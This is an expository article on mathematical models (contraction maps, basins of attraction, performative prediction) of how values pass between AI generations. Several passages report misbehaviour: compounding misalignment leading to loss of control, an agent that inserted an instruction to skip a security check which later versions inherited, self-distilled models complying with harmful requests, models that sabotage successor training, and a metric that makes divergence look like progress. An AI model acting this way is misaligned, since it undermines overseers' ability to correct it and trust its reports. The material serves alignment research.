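# Fixed-point and contraction models of value transmission across AI generations

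## Successive AI generations as an iterated map

AI companies increasingly use their existing models to build new ones. A language model may write part of the text that its successor learns from, grade the successor's answers or write the software that trains it. The older model's values, its stable tendencies in what it favours and how it behaves, can therefore affect the values of the newer one, which will then help to build the next. Fixed-point and contraction models of value transmission describe this succession as an iterated map, which applies a single rule repeatedly, using each result as the next input. The aim is to find out whether, over many generations, the values of AI models would settle near those that people intended, settle somewhere else or keep moving away.

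In these mathematical models, a generation is one AI model or family of models in a line of successors. A handover is a step in which one generation helps to train, judge or design the next.

### What passes through a handover

The most direct way for one AI generation to pass values to the next is through training data. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Claude uses this constitution to write example conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of this material. The rankings matter as much as the writing because a model can pass on its preferences by scoring responses it didn't write.

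Models also write the code. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude already writes most of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still choose which research problems to work on. Models can also affect the target itself, since Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input while its staff were writing the constitution. Giving input is much less than drafting the document, but it means that even the statement of what people intend is not wholly independent of the models.

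A single project can use several of these routes at once. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly downloadable models to hold different views of what the word "I" refers to. Hao and Ho wrote 100 seed questions, Claude Opus 5 rephrased them, Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, and Opus 5 checked every pair for forbidden content. A newer model, Fable 5.1, helped to design the tests and write the training code. None of the five trained models was a successor to Claude, but this division of labour shows that several older models of different ages may influence a new one.

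### The one-line map

The rule, usually written F, turns the state of one generation into the state of the next. The state is the generation's values. A full description of those would take a great many numbers, so the simplest version keeps only one, the deviation x: how far a generation's values lie from the intended values v, the values that the people responsible meant the AI to have. A model with x = 0 has exactly the intended values. The simplest rule for x is a straight line:

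x(n+1) = k·x(n) + δ

The contraction factor k is the largest factor by which one handover can multiply the distance between two starting points. If the map is a straight line, k is the share of the current deviation that reaches the next generation. When k is below 1, two lines of models that start with different values grow more alike. The handover error δ is the error a handover would add even if the current generation had exactly the intended values.

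Suppose the first model starts at x = 1 and δ is 0.1, in whatever unit measures the deviation. Five handovers then give:

| Generation | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.100 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 1.420 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 1.300 | 1.662 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1.400 | 1.928 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 1.500 | 2.221 |

With k = 0.5 the deviation closes in on 0.2. That number is a fixed point, a set of values that a handover reproduces unchanged: half of 0.2, plus 0.1, is 0.2 again. Setting x(n+1) equal to x(n) gives the general formula, x* = δ/(1 − k). Subtracting x* from both sides of the rule then shows what happens everywhere else:

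x(n+1) − x* = k·(x(n) − x*)

Each handover multiplies the distance to the fixed point by k. At k = 0.5 the distance halves each time, so the fixed point is stable and a line of models pushed away from it will return.

At k = 1.1 the formula gives a fixed point at x* = −1, a deviation of the same size as the starting one but in the opposite direction. A generation exactly at that point would reproduce itself, but for any other generation the distance from it grows by 10% per handover, so the fixed point is unstable. At k = 1 there is no fixed point, since no number equals itself plus 0.1. If δ were exactly zero as well, copying would be perfect and every value, good or bad, would be a fixed point.

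A straight-line rule draws every starting value to the same fixed point when k is below 1 and draws none when k is above 1. A curved rule can draw some starting values to a fixed point and not others. For example, x(n+1) = x(n)/2 + x(n)³/2 has a stable fixed point at 0 and unstable ones at 1 and −1. A start at 0.9 leads to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17, while a start at 1.1 leads to 1.22, 1.51, 2.46, 8.67 and then about 330. A fixed point's basin of attraction is the set of starting values from which repeated handovers lead to it. Here the basin of 0 lies between −1 and 1, so a small difference in starting value near either edge can determine whether later generations approach 0 or move ever further from it.

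Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, derived a rule with such an edge for distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their state is a number K that measures how well a model tells ordinary requests from hazardous ones:

K = ln[R/(1 − R)] + ln[S/(1 − S)]

K measures how well a model separates ordinary requests from hazardous ones. It is calculated from R, the probability that the model answers an ordinary request, and S, the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. A model that answers both kinds equally often has K = 0, and one that gets each kind right 85% of the time has a K of about 3.5. At every handover, the student loses some of K because it is smaller than its teacher and regains some by imitating the teacher. For some settings, this produces two stable fixed points, one at K = 0 and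 one at a high K, with an unstable one in between. If the first teacher starts above the unstable point, its descendants keep the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, but if it starts below, they eventually lose it. Du and colleagues checked the formula for K against published data from a real model at different refusal thresholds. They derived their prediction about many generations from the equations and did not test it on a succession of models.

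All these rules make two questionable simplifications. First, they apply the same F every time, whereas developers change their methods, data and model designs between generations, so k and δ would drift too. Second, they let each generation depend only on the last one. Hao and Ho's mixture of three Claude models suggests otherwise. Expanding the state to include several recent models would fix this but make the calculation harder.

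### The case for a broad basin

The idea of a basin entered the debate about AI succession chiefly through *Corrigibility* (2017), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He called an agent corrigible if it helps people to find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in effective control of it. His argument starts with an ordinary agent, which prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If such an agent has picked up a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists in later generations and further copying errors add to it, as in the column for k = 1.

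A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own differ. It doesn't need to know those preferences exactly, only that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. A whole neighbourhood of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same place, and developers only have to land somewhere in that neighbourhood. Christiano compared having to hit an exact point to crossing a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and having a neighbourhood to aim for to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slope returns the walker to the path. In the vocabulary of iterated maps, the slope is a restoring force, which moves the next generation back towards the fixed point after a deviation.

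Christiano expected an AI to be good enough at this because the crucial judgements are easy. Predicting that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they object to being misled, doesn't require a detailed model of human preferences, and a more capable agent should find it easier still. He excluded from the basin an agent that has nearly the right long-term values but accepts correction only as a means to its own ends, because a slight difference in values makes it an adversary of its overseer. He granted that some small changes to an agent's design would also move it out of the basin, and he described the whole argument as informal.

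Christiano's argument gives the direction of the push but little information about its strength, and it does not estimate k. An agent that sincerely tries to give its successor the overseer's preferences must still learn what they are and then produce a model that has them. If training introduces errors faster than the agent can remove them, the successor will end up further from those preferences than the agent was.

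*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) makes the related point that correction only works on flaws that somebody notices. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will quickly fix the leaks that show up on the lake, and after that they will learn nothing more from the tests. The storm corresponds to the situation of an AI that has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Gillen expects that even a cooperative AI would be guessing about its own future flaws, much as its developers are. On this view, correction still pulls the AI back toward the intended values when a deviation is visible, but not when it is invisible.

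Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, had found Christiano's argument persuasive but then noticed that the overseer may be wrong too. People overweight the values of their current religion or ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, reward certainty over doubt, and may make careless choices once powerful AI offers them new experiences or ways to alter themselves. An overseer together with a perfectly corrigible AI is therefore an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true values. Suppose the intended values v lie 0.4 away from the values the overseer would hold without these mistakes. Even if successive models reduced x to zero, the 0.4 would remain, whatever the size of k.

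Dai argued that we can conclude corrigible AI is safe only if there is a second basin, around true human values, in which people and AI together gradually correct the overseer. Dai acknowledged that this assumes people can be mistaken about their own values, which some philosophers would deny. If the second basin exists and is broad, it would allow errors to be corrected just as well in an AI that tries to learn human values directly, and the corrigibility Christiano favors would lose much of its advantage.

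The discussion under Dai's post did not settle whether the second basin exists. One commenter guessed that it is thin along some dimensions and thick along others. Another doubted that it would lead to a single outcome, since over several human lifetimes the AI shapes the society in which people form their opinions, and those people then correct the AI. A sequence of steps that each look reasonable at the time could end at any of several stable outcomes, some of which people today would find appalling. This worry seems hard to dismiss, because this could happen without deception or bad intent.

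Roger Dearnaley, in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, reached a basin by a different road. An evolved creature has interests of its own, but someone built an AI for a purpose, so a mismatch between its goals and its makers' is a design flaw in the same sense as a crooked wing on an aircraft. A capable AI could work this out for itself. Dearnaley listed what it must accept for the correction to start:

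- Fallible people built its goals, which may therefore be wrong. Consulting those same goals about whether to change them is useless, because the answer will always be no.
- People would want its goals to match theirs as closely as possible.
- For a constructed agent that match is the correct specification, and any mismatch is a fault to repair.
- Where its own wishes and people's wishes conflict, people's wishes win.

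Dearnaley noted that others had already described such a basin for AI systems explicitly designed to learn human values. He added the claim that nobody needs to design for it, because any approximately aligned AI that holds these four propositions will reach it. He also applied this argument to chains of AIs building AIs. Copying errors accumulate in biological evolution because a mutated organism cannot return to the earlier version, whereas an intelligent builder that discovers a fault can look up the old specification and restore it.

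The argument depends most on the fourth proposition, which is a value rather than a fact that an AI could discover by being clever. An AI that accepts the first three but lacks the fourth knows that its makers would call it faulty and has no reason to care. Dearnaley asked GPT-4 whether people would want an AI with mistaken goals to correct them, and took its reassuring reply as a sign that the model was already inside the basin. The reply is better evidence that GPT-4 had learned the first two propositions than that it would act on the fourth. The point about specifications is also weaker for present systems than it sounds. A language model's values come from training, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, so a builder cannot recover the values just by returning to the document. Dearnaley conceded that the first dangerous AI will come before alignment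 technology is mature, and that "corrected" could cover an AI that recognises its mistake only after humanity has lost control.

### The worry about compounding

Small faults may instead grow from one generation to the next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors, and warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also describes a hopeful alternative in which the models are aligned and skilled enough to solve problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to halt development. Anthropic does not claim to know which outcome is likelier, and adds that people may fail to build the tools that would show which path they are on.

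"Compound" can mean two things in the linear model. When k = 1, errors add up, and when k is above 1, each handover also amplifies the existing error. The difference is hard to see at first but eventually becomes large. If the first model is perfect (x = 0) and δ = 0.1 as before, the deviation after one handover is 0.1 for any k. After the second, it is 0.15 for k = 0.5, 0.20 for k = 1 and 0.21 for k = 1.1. After the twentieth, it is 0.2, 2.0 and 5.7. A developer who has seen only one or two handovers, with imperfect measurements, could easily mistake one of these cases for another. This makes Anthropic's doubt about the two paths precise.

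Experiments provide some evidence for each kind of growth. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Contaminated test tasks led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The deviation persisted because nothing in the loop corrected it, much as it would with k = 1. Deterioration can also be faster. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that safe models complied with more and more harmful requests as they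 trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Neither experiment involved a company building its next flagship model with staff checking the result, so neither gives a value of k for that case.

### Existence, stability and location

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: whether a fixed point exists, whether it is stable, and whether it lies near the intended values. Existence is easy to establish, because exact copying makes every set of values a fixed point, including terrible ones. An unstable fixed point is useful only to someone who can hit it exactly. Christiano and Dearnaley argue for stability, while Anthropic warns that it may not hold. Dai accepts that a stable fixed point exists but questions whether it lies near the intended values.

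For a rule whose contraction factor is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and is stable, but it does not determine where that point lies. With k = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, the fixed point is x = 3, and a line of models that began with exactly the intended values would converge to it. In Du and colleagues' model, the state in which an AI cannot tell a hazardous request from an ordinary one is stable for many settings. A developer who saw successive models becoming more alike would have good evidence that they were approaching a stable fixed point, but no evidence about whether it was the right one.

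## When repeated handovers converge, and how close to the intended values

The straight-line rule x(n+1) = k·x(n) + δ describes a model's values with a single number. Real handovers are unlikely to be so simple, but most of the rule's lessons hold more generally. A theorem by Stefan Banach covers curved rules and values that take many numbers to describe, provided that one handover shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least a fixed proportion. Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, calls it the most basic fixed-point theorem in analysis and traces it to Banach's 1920 doctoral thesis.

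### Banach's theorem and its conditions

Write d(x, y) for the distance between two sets of values x and y. (Whether AI values have a meaningful distance is a separate problem; suppose for now that they do.) The theorem has three conditions:

- The space of possible values is complete. If a sequence of points bunches together ever more tightly, the space contains the point that the sequence approaches.
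- The rule F maps the space into itself, so a handover from any point in the space leads to another point in it.
- F is a contraction. There is one number k below 1 such that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k·d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

Under these conditions F has exactly one fixed point x*, and repeated handovers lead to it from every starting point.

To prove this, let D be the distance between generations 0 and 1. Each handover multiplies distances by at most k, so generations 1 and 2 are at most kD apart, generations 2 and 3 are at most k²D apart, and so on. The steps after generation n add up to at most kⁿD/(1 − k), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Later generations therefore get arbitrarily close to each other and, because the space is complete, converge to a limit. Applying F to the sequence shifts it by one place, which doesn't change the limit, so the limit is a fixed point. F leaves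 the distance between any two fixed points unchanged but shrinks every nonzero distance, so there is only one fixed point.

By the same reasoning, the distance to the fixed point after n handovers is at most kⁿ times the initial distance. At k = 0.9, cutting the distance to a hundredth can take 44 handovers, or 22 years for a company that releases two generations a year. Where the values end up may therefore matter less than how far they deviate along the way.

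Completeness is the easiest condition for a line of AI models to meet. Any description of values as a list of numbers meets it if the permitted ranges include their endpoints. The requirement that handovers map the space into itself is harder to meet, because the same list must describe every later generation. The list would fail to do so if a successor gained new abilities and, with them, preferences that the list has no entry for. The condition also assumes that a handover happens from every point in the space, including points where a model would refuse to help train its successor or would sabotage the training.

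Contraction is the strictest condition, because it must hold for every pair of starting values with the same k below 1. Shrinking every distance by some amount is not enough to guarantee a fixed point. For example, the rule x(n+1) = x(n) + 1/x(n), for x of at least 1, brings any two starting points closer together but has no fixed point. Starting from 1, it gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.24, and the values grow without bound. The proportional shrinkage approaches zero as x grows, so no single k below 1 works for all pairs.

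Small changes between successive generations are weak evidence that the models are close to the fixed point unless the developer also knows the contraction constant k. According to lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the latest generation's distance from the fixed point is at most k/(1 − k) times the size of the latest step. If two successive generations differ by 0.1, the newer one is at most 0.1 from the fixed point when k = 0.5, but it could be 9.9 away when k = 0.99.

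### How far the fixed point can lie from the intended values

The intended values v enter the argument through the handover error δ, which in this general setting is the distance d(F(v), v) between the intended values and what a handover would make of them. Because x* reproduces itself, its distance from v equals the distance from F(x*) to v. A detour through F(v) cannot be shorter than the direct route, so

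d(x*, v) ≤ d(F(x*), F(v)) + d(F(v), v) ≤ k·d(x*, v) + δ

and rearranging gives

d(x*, v) ≤ δ/(1 − k).

| k | Greatest distance of the fixed point from v, if δ = 1 | Handovers that cut the distance to the fixed point to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

The difference between k = 0.9 and k = 0.99 would be hard to detect in an experiment on one handover, but the higher value makes the bound on the deviation ten times larger. Near k = 1, slightly stronger contraction reduces this bound as much as a large improvement in accuracy. For example, lowering k from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the bound, just as halving δ would.

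The bound is a worst case, which occurs when each handover's error points the same way as the inherited deviation. If handovers overshoot, so that each generation lands on the opposite side of the fixed point from the one before, the errors partly cancel. With x(n+1) = −0.9·x(n) + 1, the contraction factor is still 0.9, but the fixed point lies at 0.53 instead of 10. A similar detour argument shows that the fixed point can never be closer to v than δ/(1 + k), which is also 0.53 here. A contracting line of models therefore converges to exactly the intended values only if δ is zero.

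The University of Pennsylvania's *Contraction Mapping Principle* gives a related result for two rules. If the first rule contracts with factor k, and the two rules' outputs for the same input never differ by more than c, then any fixed point of the second lies within c/(1 − k) of the first's. For example, if an AI developer adopts a new training method that alters each successor by no more than 0.1, the values that the successors eventually settle on could move by as much as 10 when k = 0.99.

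δ is hard to estimate because it is the error that would follow a generation with exactly the intended values, and no such generation exists. Real models can still provide an upper bound. If a model has deviation e and its successor has deviation e′, then δ is at most e′ + k·e. But if both deviations are 1 and k = 0.9, this shows only that δ is at most 1.9, and it assumes that the deviations can be measured.

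### When contraction holds only near the intended values

Nobody argues that AI handovers contract everywhere, and Christiano expected some starting points to lie outside his ravine. The University of British Columbia's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* states a local version of the theorem for a ball around a chosen point. Suppose F contracts with factor k inside a ball of radius R around v. If a generation lies in the ball, its successor is at most kR + δ from v. When δ ≤ (1 − k)R, that distance is at most R, so the successor also lies in the ball. Banach's theorem then applies with the ball as the whole space, and the fixed point again lies within δ/(1 − k) of v.

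This condition relates the width of the basin to the error per handover, which discussions of basins usually treat separately. For example, a handover error δ can be added to the curved rule x/2 + x³/2, whose basin runs from −1 to 1. The rule's slope never exceeds 2/3 within 1/3 of zero, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point in that range for any δ up to (1 − 2/3)/3, or about 0.11. With δ = 0.1, the fixed point is at about 0.21, within the bound of 0.3.

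The theorem is conservative in this case, since a stable fixed point survives until δ reaches about 0.19. At δ = 0.2 there is no stable fixed point, and a line that starts with exactly the intended values moves to 0.2, 0.30 and 0.37, drifts slowly for a while, and then diverges. An error of a fifth of the basin's half-width at δ = 0 is thus enough to eliminate the basin. Drawing a conclusion about many generations from a broad basin around good values therefore requires an estimate of the error per handover.

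### Handovers that change from one generation to the next

So far F has stayed the same throughout, which no real line of AI models will satisfy. Let F(n) be the rule for handover n, with its own contraction factor k(n) and its own handover error δ(n), and let e(n) be the deviation of generation n from v. The same detour, this time through the point to which F(n) takes v, gives

e(n+1) ≤ k(n)·e(n) + δ(n).

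If the people responsible also revise what they intend, the distance that v has moved joins the right-hand side as a further error.

Growing capability could raise or lower both δ(n) and k(n). Christiano expected more capable agents to be better at predicting what their overseers want, which would lower δ(n) and perhaps k(n). But a more capable model may also do more of its successor's training and so pass on more of its own deviation, which would raise k(n). New abilities also bring situations that nobody considered when writing down the intended values, as in Gillen's comparison with a ship tested only on a lake, and these would raise δ(n).

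If the first model is perfect and δ stays at 1, the deviation after 20 handovers is 8.8 for k = 0.9 and about 57 for k = 1.1. Ten handovers at k = 0.9 followed by ten at k = 1.1 give a deviation of 32.8. The reverse order gives 12.1, because later contraction also shrinks earlier errors. Good early results would therefore be little protection if oversight weakened just as the models became capable.

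*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines which convergence results still hold when the rule changes between handovers, for predictive models that developers repeatedly retrain on new data. If every k(n) stays below some number q < 1, two lines that undergo the same sequence of handovers still approach each other, and each handover leaves at most a fraction q of the gap between them. If the changing rules settle down, each line converges to the fixed point of the rule they settle on. If the rules do not settle, the two lines may come to agree while both keep changing. For example, a rule that alternates between two forms can leave the models alternating forever.

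It also matters whether k(n) approaches 1. Hardt considered a language model trained on a mix of fresh text from a fixed source and text from the previous model, and assumed that training reproduces the mix perfectly. The share of text from the previous model then serves as k(n). If the fresh share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original deviation still dies out, but if it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the deviation remains, even though every handover shrinks it. The deviation dies out exactly when the fresh shares add up to infinity. These results depend on perfect training, which means δ = 0. With any constant error in one direction, the deviation would grow without limit under both schedules.

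Hardt also showed how to estimate the contraction factor from three consecutive models, provided that the rule stays the same. In one dimension, the estimate is the second change divided by the first. If a line has deviations of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the changes are −0.4 and −0.2, so k is 0.5 and the fixed point is 0.2. A developer can calculate this before the line converges. The method fails when the rule changes. Suppose k is 0.9 throughout, the first model is perfect, and δ rises from 1 to 1.2 between the first and second handovers. The deviations are then 0, 1 and 2.1, and the ratio of the changes is 1.1. A developer would conclude that the line was diverging, when only the handover error had grown. Real developers will face this problem because they seldom train two generations in the same way.

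### Performative prediction

A well-developed theory in machine learning derives a contraction factor from the details of training. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied predictions that change the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the current model helped create. AI models that write or select training text for their successors shape the next generation in the same way.

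Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. Retraining picks the parameters θ(n+1) that have the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on data from D(θ(n)). Perdomo and colleagues called a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. Whether retraining converges depends on three constants:

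- The sensitivity ε is the most by which the data change when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two data distributions is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how strongly data affect training. It is the most by which the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes when a data point moves by one unit.
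- The strong convexity γ measures how firmly the data hold the parameters in place. If the loss is a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom, γ is the least rate at which its sides steepen with distance from the bottom.

Take two models that are one unit apart, with ε = 0.2, β = 3 and γ = 1. Their data differ by at most 0.2, so at any given parameters the slopes of their two loss bowls differ by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. At the bottom of the second bowl the second slope is zero, which means that the first bowl's slope there is at most 0.6. But the first bowl steepens by at least 1 per unit of distance from its own bottom, so the two bottoms are at most 0.6 apart. These bottoms are the two retrained models. One round of retraining has shrunk the distance from 1 to at most 0.6, and in general

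k = εβ/γ.

Retraining is a contraction when ε < γ/β. By Banach's theorem, there is then a unique stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the threshold is sharp. The model predicts one number θ, its loss is the squared error, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. Squared error has β = γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. The best prediction is the observed outcome itself, so retraining becomes θ(n+1) = 1 + εθ(n), the one-line map with k = ε and δ = 1. With ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 2. At ε = 1, each prediction exceeds the last by 1 and no stable model exists. Above 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. At ε = 1.1, twenty rounds from zero give 57, as before.

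Weak influence alone isn't enough either. If the loss is linear rather than bowl-shaped, retraining can flip between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. It can also cycle if a small change in the model makes the data jump. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no prediction is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common because people act on cutoffs. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. AI developers also use a cutoff when they keep only the training examples that a grading model scores above a certain level, although the total effect may still be gradual if there are many examples with a wide range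 of scores.

The formula for k does not apply directly to large neural networks, because their loss lacks the single-bowl shape that γ requires. The distance in the theorem is between parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can behave alike. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model always gives rise to the same data, whatever came before it. The comparison inside the formula does seem to carry over to AI values. A handover contracts when the successor's training data respond weakly to the current model and strongly constrain what the successor learns. The response is weaker still if only part of the data responds, as in partially performative prediction.

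### The gap between stable and optimal

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that model brings about. The two can differ even in simple cases, such as their example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a base effect of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable parameter is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33. They proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

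This guarantee is weak when L is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The data consist of a single point at εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where z is the data point. Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each time, so it converges to the unique stable point at 0, consistent with the theorem. But a model's loss on its own data is −0.3θ², which is highest at that point. A line of models that starts at θ = 10 has a loss of −30, then −19.2 and −12.3 in the next two generations, and the loss converges to 0. Each round of retraining improves the fit to the current data but makes the result worse once the new model is in use. The guaranteed bound on the distance between the stable and optimal points is 16 here, which is too loose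 to help because they are only 10 apart.

This can happen whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, where retraining provably converges. By widening the range of θ, Miller and colleagues could make the loss at the stable point exceed the best possible loss by any amount. They compared a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas meet with agreement there but may be unreasonable anywhere else.

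Ordinary testing would not expose the problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that anyone can check a model's stability by collecting current data, training a new model on them and seeing whether it does better. But current data generally do not show how another model would perform after its own use had changed the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that confirming a model is optimal would require comparing it with every possible model, each on the data that result from its use.

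For AI values the gap is wider still, since even the optimal model need not be the intended one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between achieving a low loss by learning the current data well and achieving it by steering people towards behaviour that better suits the model's objective. An AI that made its users more predictable would score well in the second way, but few people would have intended that. Unlike convergence itself, the bound δ/(1 − k) is informative about quality, but only because δ is an error measured from v, and retraining to convergence doesn't reveal the size of δ.

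### Stability under weaker conditions

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a cleverer method than plain retraining could find a stable model when the model's influence is strong enough to put εβ/γ above 1. They proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by departing alone. Such problems have solutions, but nobody expects a fast general method for finding them. The difficulty arises when the model has many dimensions. In one dimension, simple algebra gives the stable point of the rule 1 + 1.1θ as −10. With many dimensions, the problem is hard even with a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

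Farina and Perdomo avoided this obstacle by allowing a developer to keep several models and pick one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that results from using the mixture. They proved that any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight produces a nearly stable mixture, whatever effect the models have on the data. In the example with the jump at 1/2, retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1, but retraining on all the data so far averages the zeros and ones, so the predictions settle at 1/2. This is also the optimal prediction, though stable mixtures are not optimal in general.

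The practical burden is the number of models that someone must release and observe. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced this number to roughly d·log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the permitted error, and showed that for high accuracy it can hardly be reduced further in the worst case. This helps a platform with a small model, but the number is still out of reach for language models with billions of parameters and a few releases a year.

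Farina and Perdomo also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the mixture's parameters is itself a stable model. This includes the threshold εβ/γ = 1, where the rule θ(n+1) = 1 + θ(n) had no stable point, because they confine the parameters to a bounded region. If θ cannot exceed 10, for example, the predictions climb to 10 and stop there. The limit creates the fixed point, and the choice of limit determines its location.

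Hardt's result on strong influence is the most encouraging of these for AI succession, because it identifies where successive models settle. Suppose the outcome is s + 3f, where f is the current model's prediction and s is a "stable signal", a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. Plain retraining diverges, since k = 3. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which divides each retrained prediction by 1 + p, where p is the strength of the penalty. With p = 6, k falls to 3/7 and the predictions settle at s/4, which has the right direction but only a quarter of the right size. If s is what people intended, the penalty introduces a handover error δ of 3s/7, and δ/(1 − k) equals the remaining shortfall, 3s/4. In Hardt's setting, a developer who knows the strength of the feedback can undo the shrinkage afterwards. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that, in general, a penalty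 strong enough to force contraction may remove the stable points worth finding.

Hardt illustrates the principle with an example in which clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality, but it would settle just as reliably on any other influence that does not depend on the model. If the people who rate an AI's answers consistently prefer flattery, retraining would settle on that preference too.

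## Whether AI values have a meaningful distance

Claiming that a handover halves the deviation from the intended values v requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of values. The results so far assume such a distance. The choice of distance matters because the same line of models can converge under one and diverge under another.

### Why contraction alone proves little

Banach's theorem requires a metric, which is a rule d that gives a number for every pair of points. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, list four conditions:

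- d(x, y) is never negative.
- d(x, y) is zero exactly when x and y are the same point.
- d(x, y) equals d(y, x).
- A detour is never shorter than the direct route: d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y).

A metric need not reflect anything people care about. For example, setting the distance between any two different models to 1 gives a metric, but it makes a preference for semicolons as large a deviation as a wish to deceive.

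The conditions are so loose that almost any rule with a single fixed point is a contraction under some metric, as Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959. Let F be a map from a set to itself, and suppose that F and each of its iterates (F applied twice, three times and so on) have the same point as their only fixed point. Then for every number c strictly between 0 and 1, there is a metric under which the set is complete and F is a contraction with factor c. F doesn't have to be continuous, and repeated handovers don't have to approach the fixed point in any ordinary sense.

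The condition on iterates excludes cycles. The map that turns x into −x has 0 as its only fixed point, but applying it twice returns every number to itself. Since it swaps 1 and −1, it doesn't bring them closer together under any metric. The theorem also excludes maps with several fixed points, such as x/2 + x³/2.

Under the rule x(n+1) = 1.1·x(n), values diverge from the only fixed point, the intended value 0, when distance is measured in the ordinary way. But the rule is a contraction if the distance between x and y is defined as |1/x − 1/y|, with 1/0 read as 0. This definition satisfies all four conditions for a metric and makes the number line complete, and each handover divides every distance by 1.1. If successive generations have ordinary deviations of 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, their distances from the intended value under this metric are 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75. A developer who used it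 would report steady progress. The metric is absurd because it places a deviation of 1,000 closer to the intended value than a deviation of 0.001, but only someone who already has another idea of which deviations are large can object to it.

Fewer rules can be made contractions if the new metric must agree with an original one on which sequences converge. Cobzaş (2015), in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces*, reports a theorem by Leader that covers this case. Such a metric can make F a contraction only if, under the original metric, F is continuous and every starting point leads to the fixed point, with uniform convergence near it. The rule 1.1x fails this test. Even when a rule passes, the size of k still depends on the metric. The rule x/2 has k = 0.5 under the usual distance |x − y| and k = 0.125 under |x³ − y³|, although both distances agree on which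 sequences converge.

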